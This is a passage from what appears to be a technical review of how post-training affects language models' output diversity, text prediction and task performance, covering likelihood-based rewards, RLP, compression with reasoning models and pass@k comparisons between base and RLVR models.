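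The calculation assumes that every slip causes failure, but a model can often correct a wrong step a few sentences later. If it repairs nine slips out of ten, a slip rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and the success rate rises from 0.7% to 61%. But slips can also make further slips more likely, because the model conditions on its earlier mistakes.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) provide evidence in *LLM Probability Concentration* that unrestricted sampling hurts base models. They had Llama 3 models reason through science and mathematics questions from MMLU before answering. They first used a temperature of 0.6 and *nucleus sampling*, which in this case drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. The 70B base model got 78.0% right and the Instruct version 78.5%. When both models sampled from their full distributions at a temperature of 1, the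 base model fell to 63.5% and the Instruct version only to 75.9%.

Low-probability tokens evidently derailed many of the base model's solutions, which is consistent with the compounding-error argument. However, the restricted setting nearly closed the gap without changing the network, so its log loss on human text stayed the same. The program that samples from the network can therefore supply some of the reliability an agent needs. The restricted setting was less effective for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the base model scored 54.0% with it and the Instruct version 63.0%.

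### Signs of planning in RLHF models

Li and colleagues looked for signs that RLHF models plan around their own predictability. One sign is that RLHF models predict their own text much more confidently than base models predict theirs, but the lower variety of RLHF text could alone explain this. To check, they restricted the 70B base model's sampling more tightly than the chat model's, until both produced a roughly similar share of distinct word sequences. The base model was still less confident, and remained so even when it always chose its most probable token.

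They then tested how well a model's internal activations predict its upcoming tokens. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple predictor that takes a weighted sum of the activations, on the 28th of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The probe predicted the tokens one, two and three places after the one the model was about to write. It was more accurate for the chat model on its own text than for the base model on its own text. This is weak evidence of planning, because predictable text is easier to foresee by any method. A more informative result is that the base model's activations predicted the chat model's future tokens better than the chat model's activations predicted the base model's. This suggests that the chat model writes a subset of what the base model could write.

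The most distinctive evidence comes from repeated answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF models, again choosing sampling settings that gave the models similar variety. For the RLHF model, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60% of the answers to a prompt, almost twice the base model's share. On average, a quarter of the RLHF model's answers to a prompt shared a 25-token sequence, about the length of a sentence.

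The researchers lined up the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences, to see where the repetitions fell. The RLHF answers overlapped most at the beginning and the end. They also contained *anchor spans*, strings of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the samples. When the prompt asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all the answers had the same anchor spans in the same order, with different text in between. The base model's answers to a question about gene editing had no anchor spans.

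Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint, a series of fixed points from which the model can reliably continue. But a model that had only learned that certain stock phrases earn reward would also repeat them in a regular order. Li and colleagues did not test whether blocking the anchor spans makes the rest of the answer worse, which would be one way to distinguish the two explanations.

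Yang and colleagues tried a related intervention on a DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B model. They cut its answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new continuations. Accuracy fell sharply, especially at the later cut, and they concluded that the model had committed to a path. But a new continuation sampled from the same probabilities should be right as often, on average, as the original, so the drop may come from how they selected or sampled the answers.

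### Does planning explain the loss of variety?

Planning can't be the only reason post-trained models give less varied answers, because the same thing happens when the answer is a single number and there is nothing to plan. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions for a random whole number between 0 and 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, although 7 was already the most common. The post-trained versions' answers were heavily skewed toward 7, and Meta's Instruct version gave it most of the time.

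The loss of variety may instead come from people's preference for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found this *typicality bias* in preference data. If annotators rate the more conventional of two equally good answers higher, RLHF will favour conventional answers even when variety would do no harm. Better data could then recover some of the variety without making the model a worse agent.

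The training data also affect when a model loses diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using numerical representations of sentences. The Think version first learned from chains of thought written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mixture of data. Six RL-Zero models went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

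| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In both full pipelines, the largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, not to complete a plan. But the two models that taught Think had been trained with reinforcement learning, so Think may have inherited their narrowness. The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it looks, because those models had not become much better agents. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K math problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

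Supervised fine-tuning is not always the training stage that most narrows a model's output. Yang and colleagues measured the *branching factor*, the effective number of possible next tokens at each step of a model's output, which is roughly the model's perplexity on that output. In a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42% and direct preference optimisation by 21%. For the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and direct preference optimisation by 26%.

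Across the models Yang and colleagues tested, post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. But the branching factor also fell as base models wrote, even after a prompt of random characters. When the researchers replaced the opening of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and post-trained models. Language models that continue their own text therefore share some of the self-predictability that Li and colleagues attribute to agents.

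Some of the lost variety is not worth keeping, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by looking only at correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On the math tasks, 57% to 64% remained, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% did. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a 2026 review of the topic, cites an experiment by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote a greater variety of valid programs than base models, because more of their programs worked. It also cites Lake and colleagues, who found that post-trained models often combine several viewpoints in one long answer where a base model would spread them over separate answers.

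Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in content. When Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer, the explanations became more alike after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons, although the share of distinct word pairs sometimes rose. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, post-training reduced the variety among 16 stories from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6, while their wording became more varied. A judge model still rated the post-trained stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Readers might want both quality and variety in stories, and current post-training removes much of the variety.

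### Agents sometimes need randomness

In some games, a predictable player loses. West and Potts had Llama 3.1 models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The best strategy is to choose each move with probability one third, which gives an average score of zero. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the 70B base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the Instruct version's was 50 points higher. In a game of hide-and-seek, a perfectly random hider would escape about 86% of the time. The 70B base model escaped 75.5% of the time and the Instruct version 31.0%.

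Variety also helps when a program can sample several answers and take the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues report that on GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's score by 24% and Think's by 0.4%. Think was already right far more often on a single attempt, so it had less room to improve. Reinforcement learning also needs some variety, because the optimiser has nothing to compare when all the answers to a problem are identical.

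These cases limit the planning argument but don't refute it. A player can plan to choose a hiding place at random and then carry out the rest of the plan wherever it hides. An agent's future needs to be predictable only where its plan depends on it. Li and colleagues' argument applies best to a long explanation or proof, where changing direction at random usually doesn't help.

### One network can hold both behaviours

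The conflict between prediction and action applies to a single output distribution in a single context. Suppose people open their replies to some prompt in ten equally common ways. A perfect predictor has a log loss of 3.3 bits on the opening. An agent that uses one opening 99% of the time, and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the others, has a log loss of 8.8 bits on the same human openings. But a language model can produce a different distribution for each context. If one marker in the prompt means "predict what a person would write" and another means "answer well", the same network can give even probabilities after the first and concentrated ones after the second.

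Li and colleagues object to this reply because prompts almost never fully specify the desired behaviour. Base models are also very sensitive to the most recent text, so one incoherent token can pull them away from the original request. These are good reasons why merely prompting a base model to act as an agent works badly, but they don't show that a network trained to respond to a clear marker would fail.

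Chat templates already work partly as such a marker. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with and without the template. The outputs were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. When asked for random news, a model using the template produced overwhelmingly science stories, but with a plain instruction it also produced stories about sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety, and even with the plain words "user" and "assistant" as markers, some of the loss remained.

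Context can also make a base model's predictions more concentrated. Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 70B Base write most of each answer, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped afterwards. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that certain prompts make base models behave like instruction-tuned ones and converge on similar answers. Both results suggest that base models already have this concentrated mode and that post-training makes it the default.

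Li and colleagues assume that the network's capacity is fixed. A network that both acts and predicts text might then do each slightly worse than a specialist. If a shortage of capacity caused the loss of variety, larger models should lose less of it. But Yun and colleagues found that the template reduced variety at every size of Qwen3 they tested, and West and Potts found that the 70B models' random numbers were further from uniform than the 8B models'. The perplexity gap appears smaller in larger Qwen3 models, so capacity may matter more for prediction than for variety.

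Existing post-trained models predict ordinary text worse than their base versions do, even without the chat template. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base and post-trained models predict people's behaviour, measured by log loss on people's responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, whatever the prompt format. The average differences were small, but across generations of Qwen the base models improved while the gap widened. A network can in principle both act well and predict text well, but ordinary post-training does little to preserve prediction because it never rewards the model for matching human uncertainty.

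### Restoring variety with prompts and decoding

Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. Yun and colleagues found that the template still reduced variety at high temperatures, and West and Potts found that adjusting the temperature didn't remove the bias towards particular numbers. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, including wrong ones, so it also brings back the compounding errors that post-training had reduced.

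Leaving out the template works better for open-ended writing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With templates, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without them, mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows also appeared. But leaving out the template also makes models less reliable. Yun and colleagues found that performance on tasks such as GSM8K and IFEval depends on using the same format in training and in use.

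Turning off the chain of thought is much less effective. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, variety barely recovered, and accuracy on harder tasks fell by up to 32%. They conclude that changes at inference time can't solve the problem alone. This is compatible with the results on templates. Yun and colleagues compared each post-trained model only with itself, so the increase in variety without the template doesn't mean the model became as varied as its base model.

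*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt that asks the model for several responses and a probability for each. The most typical answer to such a prompt is a varied list, so the model can produce variety even if its distribution over single answers isn't varied. But in tests in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this prompt did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

Other methods reuse the base model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a post-trained model's layers with the corresponding pretrained ones. In open-ended question answering, this made answers more varied while keeping most of them correct, and it also worked in combination with the verbalised prompt. Li and colleagues suggest a system that decides when to call a predictor and when to call an agent. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) similarly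 combines a base model with its post-trained version. In a preliminary test with Llama 3 8B, the base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse as the post-trained model's, which scored 5.95 times as high for quality. With two models, no single distribution has to both predict text and act well, but a second network must be stored and run.

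## Can one training method improve both prediction and task performance?

A single network might both predict well and perform tasks well if developers changed the reward. RLVR lets a model reason before it answers, but its right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage the model to keep any probability on other answers that might be right. Developers could instead keep the reasoning and the reinforcement learning but score the outcome with log loss, as in pretraining.

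### Changing only the reward

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested this on the 3-billion-parameter Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Given a math problem $x$, the model writes a chain of thought $z$ and then an answer $a$. The data set supplies a reference answer $a^*$. Three of the rewards they compared are

$$R_{\text{right-or-wrong}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{prob}}=\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\qquad R_{\text{log-prob}}=\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$$

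For the right-or-wrong reward, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the reference. For the probability and log-probability rewards, the program puts the reference answer after the chain of thought and measures the probability the model assigns to it. If that probability is 0.25, the right-or-wrong reward is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the probability reward is always 0.25, and the log-probability reward is −1.39. The right-or-wrong and probability rewards have the same average, so training with either encourages the same behaviour, but the probability reward is less noisy.

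Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward gives more weight to improvements at low probabilities. Raising the probability of the reference answer from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 to the probability reward, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99. The log-probability reward rises by 0.69 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second. The log-probability reward therefore heavily penalises a chain of thought that makes the reference answer very unlikely.

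The table gives the results after training with 32 chains of thought per problem. "Greedy" means picking the most probable token at each step of the answer, and "sampled" means drawing tokens at a temperature of 1. Perplexity is calculated on the reference answer after one chain of thought. The last column shows results for supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers with no chain of thought. MATH and DeepScaleR are sets of math problems with short answers.

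| Model and data | Measure | Before | Right-or-wrong | Probability | Log-probability | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy | 17.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| | Sampled | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| | Perplexity | 67.3 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy | 21.2% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 18.3% |
| | Sampled | 16.6% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 44.2% | 12.0% |
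| | Perplexity | 8.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 10.1% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| | Sampled | 5.2% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| | Perplexity | 137.3 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy | 14.0% | 38.3% | 38.7% | 37.9% | 11.5% |
| | Sampled | 11.0% | 38.6% | 36.8% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| | Perplexity | 13.1 | 34.9 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With greedy answers, the log-probability reward did about as well as the right-or-wrong reward. It did better in three of the four settings, but the lead was clear only for Llama on DeepScaleR, and each figure averages just two training runs. With 4 chains of thought per problem instead of 32, it did worse than the right-or-wrong reward by about 1.5 points in three of the four settings.

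The perplexities differ much more. The log-probability reward lowered them to between 1.6 and 2.3, while the right-or-wrong reward left them between 8.3 and 34.9. In three settings, the right-or-wrong reward still lowered perplexity from the starting model's level, as expected from the earlier formula, in which rewarded responses become more probable. Some of this improvement may come from learning the answer format. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the right-or-wrong reward nearly tripled both perplexity and the share of problems solved.

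When its answers were sampled, Llama solved 34.7% of the MATH problems after training with the log-probability reward, compared with 41.4% after right-or-wrong training. A model that keeps some probability on every plausible answer will sometimes give one of the less likely ones. For a short final answer, always taking the most probable token avoids the problem without retraining. Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't test tasks that take many steps, where compounding errors could make the problem harder to avoid.

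Supervised fine-tuning gave better perplexity than the right-or-wrong reward in every setting, but the fine-tuned models solved fewer problems than before training. They had learned what answers usually look like but had no chance to work them out. The log-probability reward also gave better perplexity than supervised fine-tuning, so the chain of thought helped the model predict as well as solve problems.

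This comparison is evidence that reinforcement learning does not by itself cause high log loss. The models, data and algorithm were the same, and the probability and log-probability rewards differ only by a logarithm. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity only on reference answers, most of them a few tokens long, to the kinds of problem used in training, and not on news stories or web pages. Their models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether a log-probability reward would prevent or repair the damage to ordinary text prediction.

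### When several answers are correct

A model can have a high log loss on the reference answer and still earn full reward, because many checkers accept equivalent answers, such as "pi" and "3.1415926". The model may give almost no probability to the form in the data set if it puts most of its probability on another accepted form.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 22,000 math problems. Ordinary RLVR raised accuracy on the test problems but didn't improve log loss on their reference answers. The paper's new method, JEPO, improved both. JEPO generates several chains of thought for each problem and trains on the logarithm of the average probability that the model then gives the reference answer. Tang and colleagues estimated that their automatic checker could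 not verify at least 40% of the reference answers, and on such problems JEPO did slightly better than RLVR, according to a judge model.

However, equivalent answers can't explain the results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, because their checker required an exact match. The high perplexity must therefore come from the model putting its probability on answers the checker would have rejected.

### Long answers

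A right-or-wrong reward is of little use for mathematical proofs, since a program can't easily check them and the model will almost never reproduce the reference word for word. The probability reward also fails because an exact match is so unlikely. Before training, Llama's log loss on a set of reference proofs was about 1.29 nats per token. This gives a 300-token proof a probability of around $10^{-168}$, so no chain of thought will noticeably change the reward. The natural log of that probability is about −387, which a slightly better chain of thought can noticeably improve.

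Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log-probability reward lowered perplexity on proofs from 3.62 to 3.04 for Llama and from 3.27 to 2.77 for Qwen. But supervised fine-tuning gave the same figures, and the chain of thought almost vanished, shrinking from 474 tokens to 9 for Llama and from 226 to 5 for Qwen, including the formatting markers. The same happened with Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long responses. Training with a log-probability reward makes the better chains of thought more probable and raises the probability of the reference answer after each of them. Once the chain of thought is empty, only the second effect is left, so the training becomes supervised fine-tuning.

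The starting models predicted long answers better directly after the question than after a chain of thought, and the probability of the reference proof tended to be lower after longer chains of thought, so reinforcement learning shortened the chains. On the short-answer problems, the chains also shrank at first but then grew back. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalizing short chains of thought and strengthening the KL penalty, both of which preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. They also tried training Llama to predict proofs after its own chains of thought before reinforcement learning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

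Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. One possibility is that the network has room to reason internally while producing a long answer, but not while producing an answer of a few tokens. Another is that reinforcement learning takes longer to identify which parts of a long chain of thought are useful. Results from Tang and colleagues give the second some support. Their JEPO models reached lower log loss on proofs than supervised fine-tuning did, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that those runs were about ten times as long as their own and used larger batches. Neither group tested whether the models wrote better proofs.

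All of these methods need a reference answer for each prompt. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such rewards can still depend on human-created references, even though nobody has to judge each response. Ordinary text doesn't have this limitation, because every token can serve as the reference answer to the text before it.

### Rewarding thoughts that help predict text

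*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary text in this way. The model reads the beginning of a document, writes a thought and then predicts the next token. In one example, a news report about a school ornament competition is cut off after "The four winning classes will". The model writes that the article is going through the logistics of the contest and will probably explain what the winners receive or how their ornaments will be displayed.

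The reward is the improvement in log-probability over a prediction made without a thought:

$$r(c)=\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the token that came next and $c$ is the thought. The baseline $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's earlier parameters. If the token has a probability of 0.2 without the thought and 0.4 with it, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. The reward, averaged over the tokens that could come next, equals the reduction in log loss.

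The baseline matters less than it appears to in the formula. For each position, the model writes 16 thoughts, and the algorithm reinforces those with above-average rewards. The baseline is the same for all 16, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average reward. This leaves the log-probability reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested, applied to ordinary text and without the supervised adjustment. Because the algorithm compares thoughts only with one another, it reinforces the least harmful ones even if every thought makes the prediction worse than not thinking at all. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that continued training turns such thoughts into useful ones.

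Training Qwen3 1.7B Base with RLP on a billion tokens of academic papers, textbooks and web text raised its average score on a set of math and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to only 30.9%. Nearly all of that difference came from science questions, on which the extra pretraining had lowered the score. On math, the two methods were less than a point apart (31.7% and 30.8%). After the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, the model trained with RLP scored 42.5%, and the one with extra pretraining scored 39.9%.

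The gains were larger for an Nvidia model with 12 billion parameters. It averaged 61.3% after RLP on 250 million tokens, while a version given additional ordinary pretraining averaged 42.8%. After identical post-training, the scores were 68.1% and 65.3%. The gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so most of what RLP added was probably something the model would have learned in post-training anyway, such as writing out its reasoning before answering.

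RLP takes far more compute per document than pretraining, even though Hatamizadeh and colleagues apply it to only one randomly chosen token in each. So they also compared the methods at equal compute, using a data set of reasoning questions. RLP on 170 million tokens scored 43.4%. Ordinary pretraining scored 35.0% on the same tokens, and 38.0% on 6 billion tokens, which they estimate took as much compute as RLP. Their estimate assumes that generating a token takes as much arithmetic as training on one. It takes only about a third as much, so the comparison probably favours ordinary pretraining. However, generation is slow for other reasons, and an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning.

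RLP also improved prediction on text unrelated to the benchmarks. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 5.83 for the base model to 4.48, a reduction of 0.38 bits per token. Reinforcement learning usually raises perplexity, but RLP lowered it while also improving benchmark scores.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not say explicitly whether the model wrote thoughts during the perplexity test, although their discussion implies that it did. If so, the improvement may come from the thoughts, and the model may predict no better without them. They give no perplexity for the model with extra ordinary pretraining, which might have improved too. They also measured perplexity before supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, so it is unclear whether the improvement would survive normal post-training. Zheng and colleagues measured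 a perplexity of 9.39 for the same base model on WikiText-2, which has the same test articles as WikiText-103, so the two groups' set-ups must have differed considerably.

Reinforcement Pre-Training, an earlier 2025 method by Dong and colleagues, also has a model think before it predicts ordinary text. According to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a second model first selects tokens that are hard to predict, and the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the real continuation and 0 if not. Under this right-or-wrong reward, a model earns the most by always predicting the most likely word, whereas under RLP's reward it does best by giving the true probabilities. Training on ordinary text is therefore not enough to make a model a good compressor if the reward is improper.

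Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who developed RLP, compared it with Reinforcement Pre-Training on Qwen3 1.7B. When both methods used the same text, RLP averaged 43.4% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 41.7%. When they used equal compute, RLP averaged 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7%. The researchers report no perplexity for the model trained with Reinforcement Pre-Training, so the comparison doesn't test whether the right-or-wrong reward made its predictions of text worse.

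### Compressing text with a model that thinks

Predictions that a model makes after generating hundreds of tokens of reasoning can still be used for compression, because the compressed file doesn't need to include those tokens. If the encoder and decoder use the same model and random seed, both can generate the same reasoning from the preceding text and compute the same probabilities for the next token. Arithmetic coding then works as usual.

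This works only if the thought depends solely on data the decoder already has. An encoder that tried 1,024 seeds and chose the one with the most helpful thoughts would have to send the decoder 10 extra bits to identify the seed. The two machines must also compute exactly the same probabilities, down to the rounding. The main drawback is the time required. The billion bytes of enwik9 come to roughly 250 million tokens, so a 2,048-token thought before each one would require generating about 500 billion tokens. A more practical compressor could generate one thought per paragraph.

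The compressor can shrink the file further by generating more than one thought and averaging the resulting probabilities for the next token. Suppose a model is equally likely to generate either of two thoughts, and it assigns the correct next token a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. If the compressor uses only one thought, the token takes either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, an average of 1.74. If it generates both and averages the probabilities, the token has a probability of 0.5 and takes 1 bit.

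Averaging the probabilities first can never be worse on average, by Jensen's inequality:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[p(y\mid x,z)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[-\log p(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction for a text $y$ that follows $x$. The right side is the average loss with one thought $z$ at a time, which the log-probability reward and RLP train a model to reduce. The right side is therefore an upper bound on the loss that the same model could achieve with enough thoughts. Tang and colleagues show that the gap between the two sides is a KL divergence, from the model's distribution over thoughts to the distribution one would infer after seeing $y$. The gap is 0.74 bits in the example, and it would be zero only if every thought gave $y$ the same probability. JEPO narrows it by averaging over several thoughts inside the logarithm, and a compressor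 could do the same by generating several thoughts from the shared seed.

For Qwen on DeepScaleR, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the loss on reference answers both with one chain of thought and with the average of 32. After right-or-wrong training, averaging reduced the loss from 3.55 nats per token to 2.38, lowering perplexity from 34.9 to about 10.8. After log-probability training, averaging reduced the loss only from 0.59 to 0.56, presumably because fewer chains of thought had led to confident wrong answers. Measuring with a single chain of thought therefore exaggerates how badly the right-or-wrong model predicts, but even with 32, its loss was much higher than the 0.76 measured after supervised fine-tuning.

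### What ordinary perplexity measurements miss

The losses on Wikipedia, C4 and BBC stories described earlier accurately measure how well a model predicts text without thinking first. But a reasoning model normally thinks before it answers, and a compressor could let it do the same. These losses may therefore understate how well the model can predict when it is allowed to think.

Thinking might also make the predictions worse, as it did at first for the long answers. A compressor can limit this loss by computing the probability of the whole text both with and without thoughts and using the average. That average is at least half of the larger probability, so the file is at most one bit longer than the better method alone would have produced. With enough computing time, the option to think can save a post-trained model many bits.

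How much it would save on ordinary text is an open question. Of the three groups that trained models with log-probability rewards, only Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured log loss on ordinary text, and their model had not yet been through normal post-training. None of the three groups tested how well a finished reasoning model predicts news stories or web pages when it can think first, or whether it then predicts them as well as its base model does.

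## Does competence at tasks come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning?

A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning can more than double the share of competition math problems that a model solves. On the *elicitation* view, the model gained the ability to solve them in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only makes it use that ability reliably. If so, a base model's task scores understate what it learned from predicting text. The *creation* view is that reinforcement learning builds abilities the base model lacks, in which case some competence comes from a source that log loss on human text doesn't measure.

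The elicitation view predates today's reasoning models. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made a capable assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*: a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. But LIMA was a chat model trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show whether long training with a reward for correct math or code adds anything.

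### Counting solved problems with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. After training, the model solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, both models are almost certain to solve the easy problem, but the base model also has a 92% chance of solving the hard one. The base model then averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

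In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) used pass@k to compare RLVR models with their starting models in math, programming and visual reasoning. The math models started from base models, and the others from instruction-tuned models. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

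The table follows one of their training runs, which started from Qwen2.5 7B Base and used GRPO. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and the test problems were not in the training data.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
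|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The loss of solvable problems mostly came later, as the gains at one attempt slowed. Part of the early gain may come from better formatting, since the base models had no worked examples in their prompts and often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Yue and colleagues also tried five other RLVR algorithms, and all six models ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at $k$ = 256.

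On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. This result supports the elicitation view less strongly than it seems to, because lucky guesses could account for many of the successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right answer in 1,024 attempts, the number that Yue and colleagues used for their AIME curves, and would solve about 19 of the 30 problems. A base model whose answers vary more than its RLVR version's also has more chances to guess correctly.

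Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 problems, and the RLVR model to 4 of 6. However, one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The programming results are more convincing, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests. In a range of programming problems whose results they list, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

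### How probable are the new answers under the old model?

Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on answers written by an RLVR model. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems. The RLVR model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more predictable answers. They inferred that the base model would be highly likely to write such answers itself.

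Two problems are a small sample, and the inference has a gap because perplexity depends on the average number of bits per token. A wordier answer can therefore have lower perplexity without being more probable. Suppose a typical base-model solution is 200 tokens long and takes 100 bits to encode with the base model, or 0.5 bits per token. An RLVR solution includes an unusual step, so its 200 essential tokens take 160 bits. It also restates the question and repeats earlier results in another 400 predictable tokens, which add only 20 bits. The total is 180 bits over 600 tokens, or 0.3 bits per token. The RLVR solution has lower perplexity, but the base model is $2^{80}$ times less likely to write it than the typical solution.

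The reverse measurement is how much probability the trained model still gives to the base model's answers. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) collected base-model solutions to the training problems and tracked their probability during RLVR. The correct solutions became steadily less probable. Pass@256, averaged over four math benchmarks, fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling, while accuracy on a single attempt rose.

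Nguyen and colleagues trace the decline to shared parameters. When a training step uses answer $y$ to problem $x$, the probability of another answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,K\,A$$

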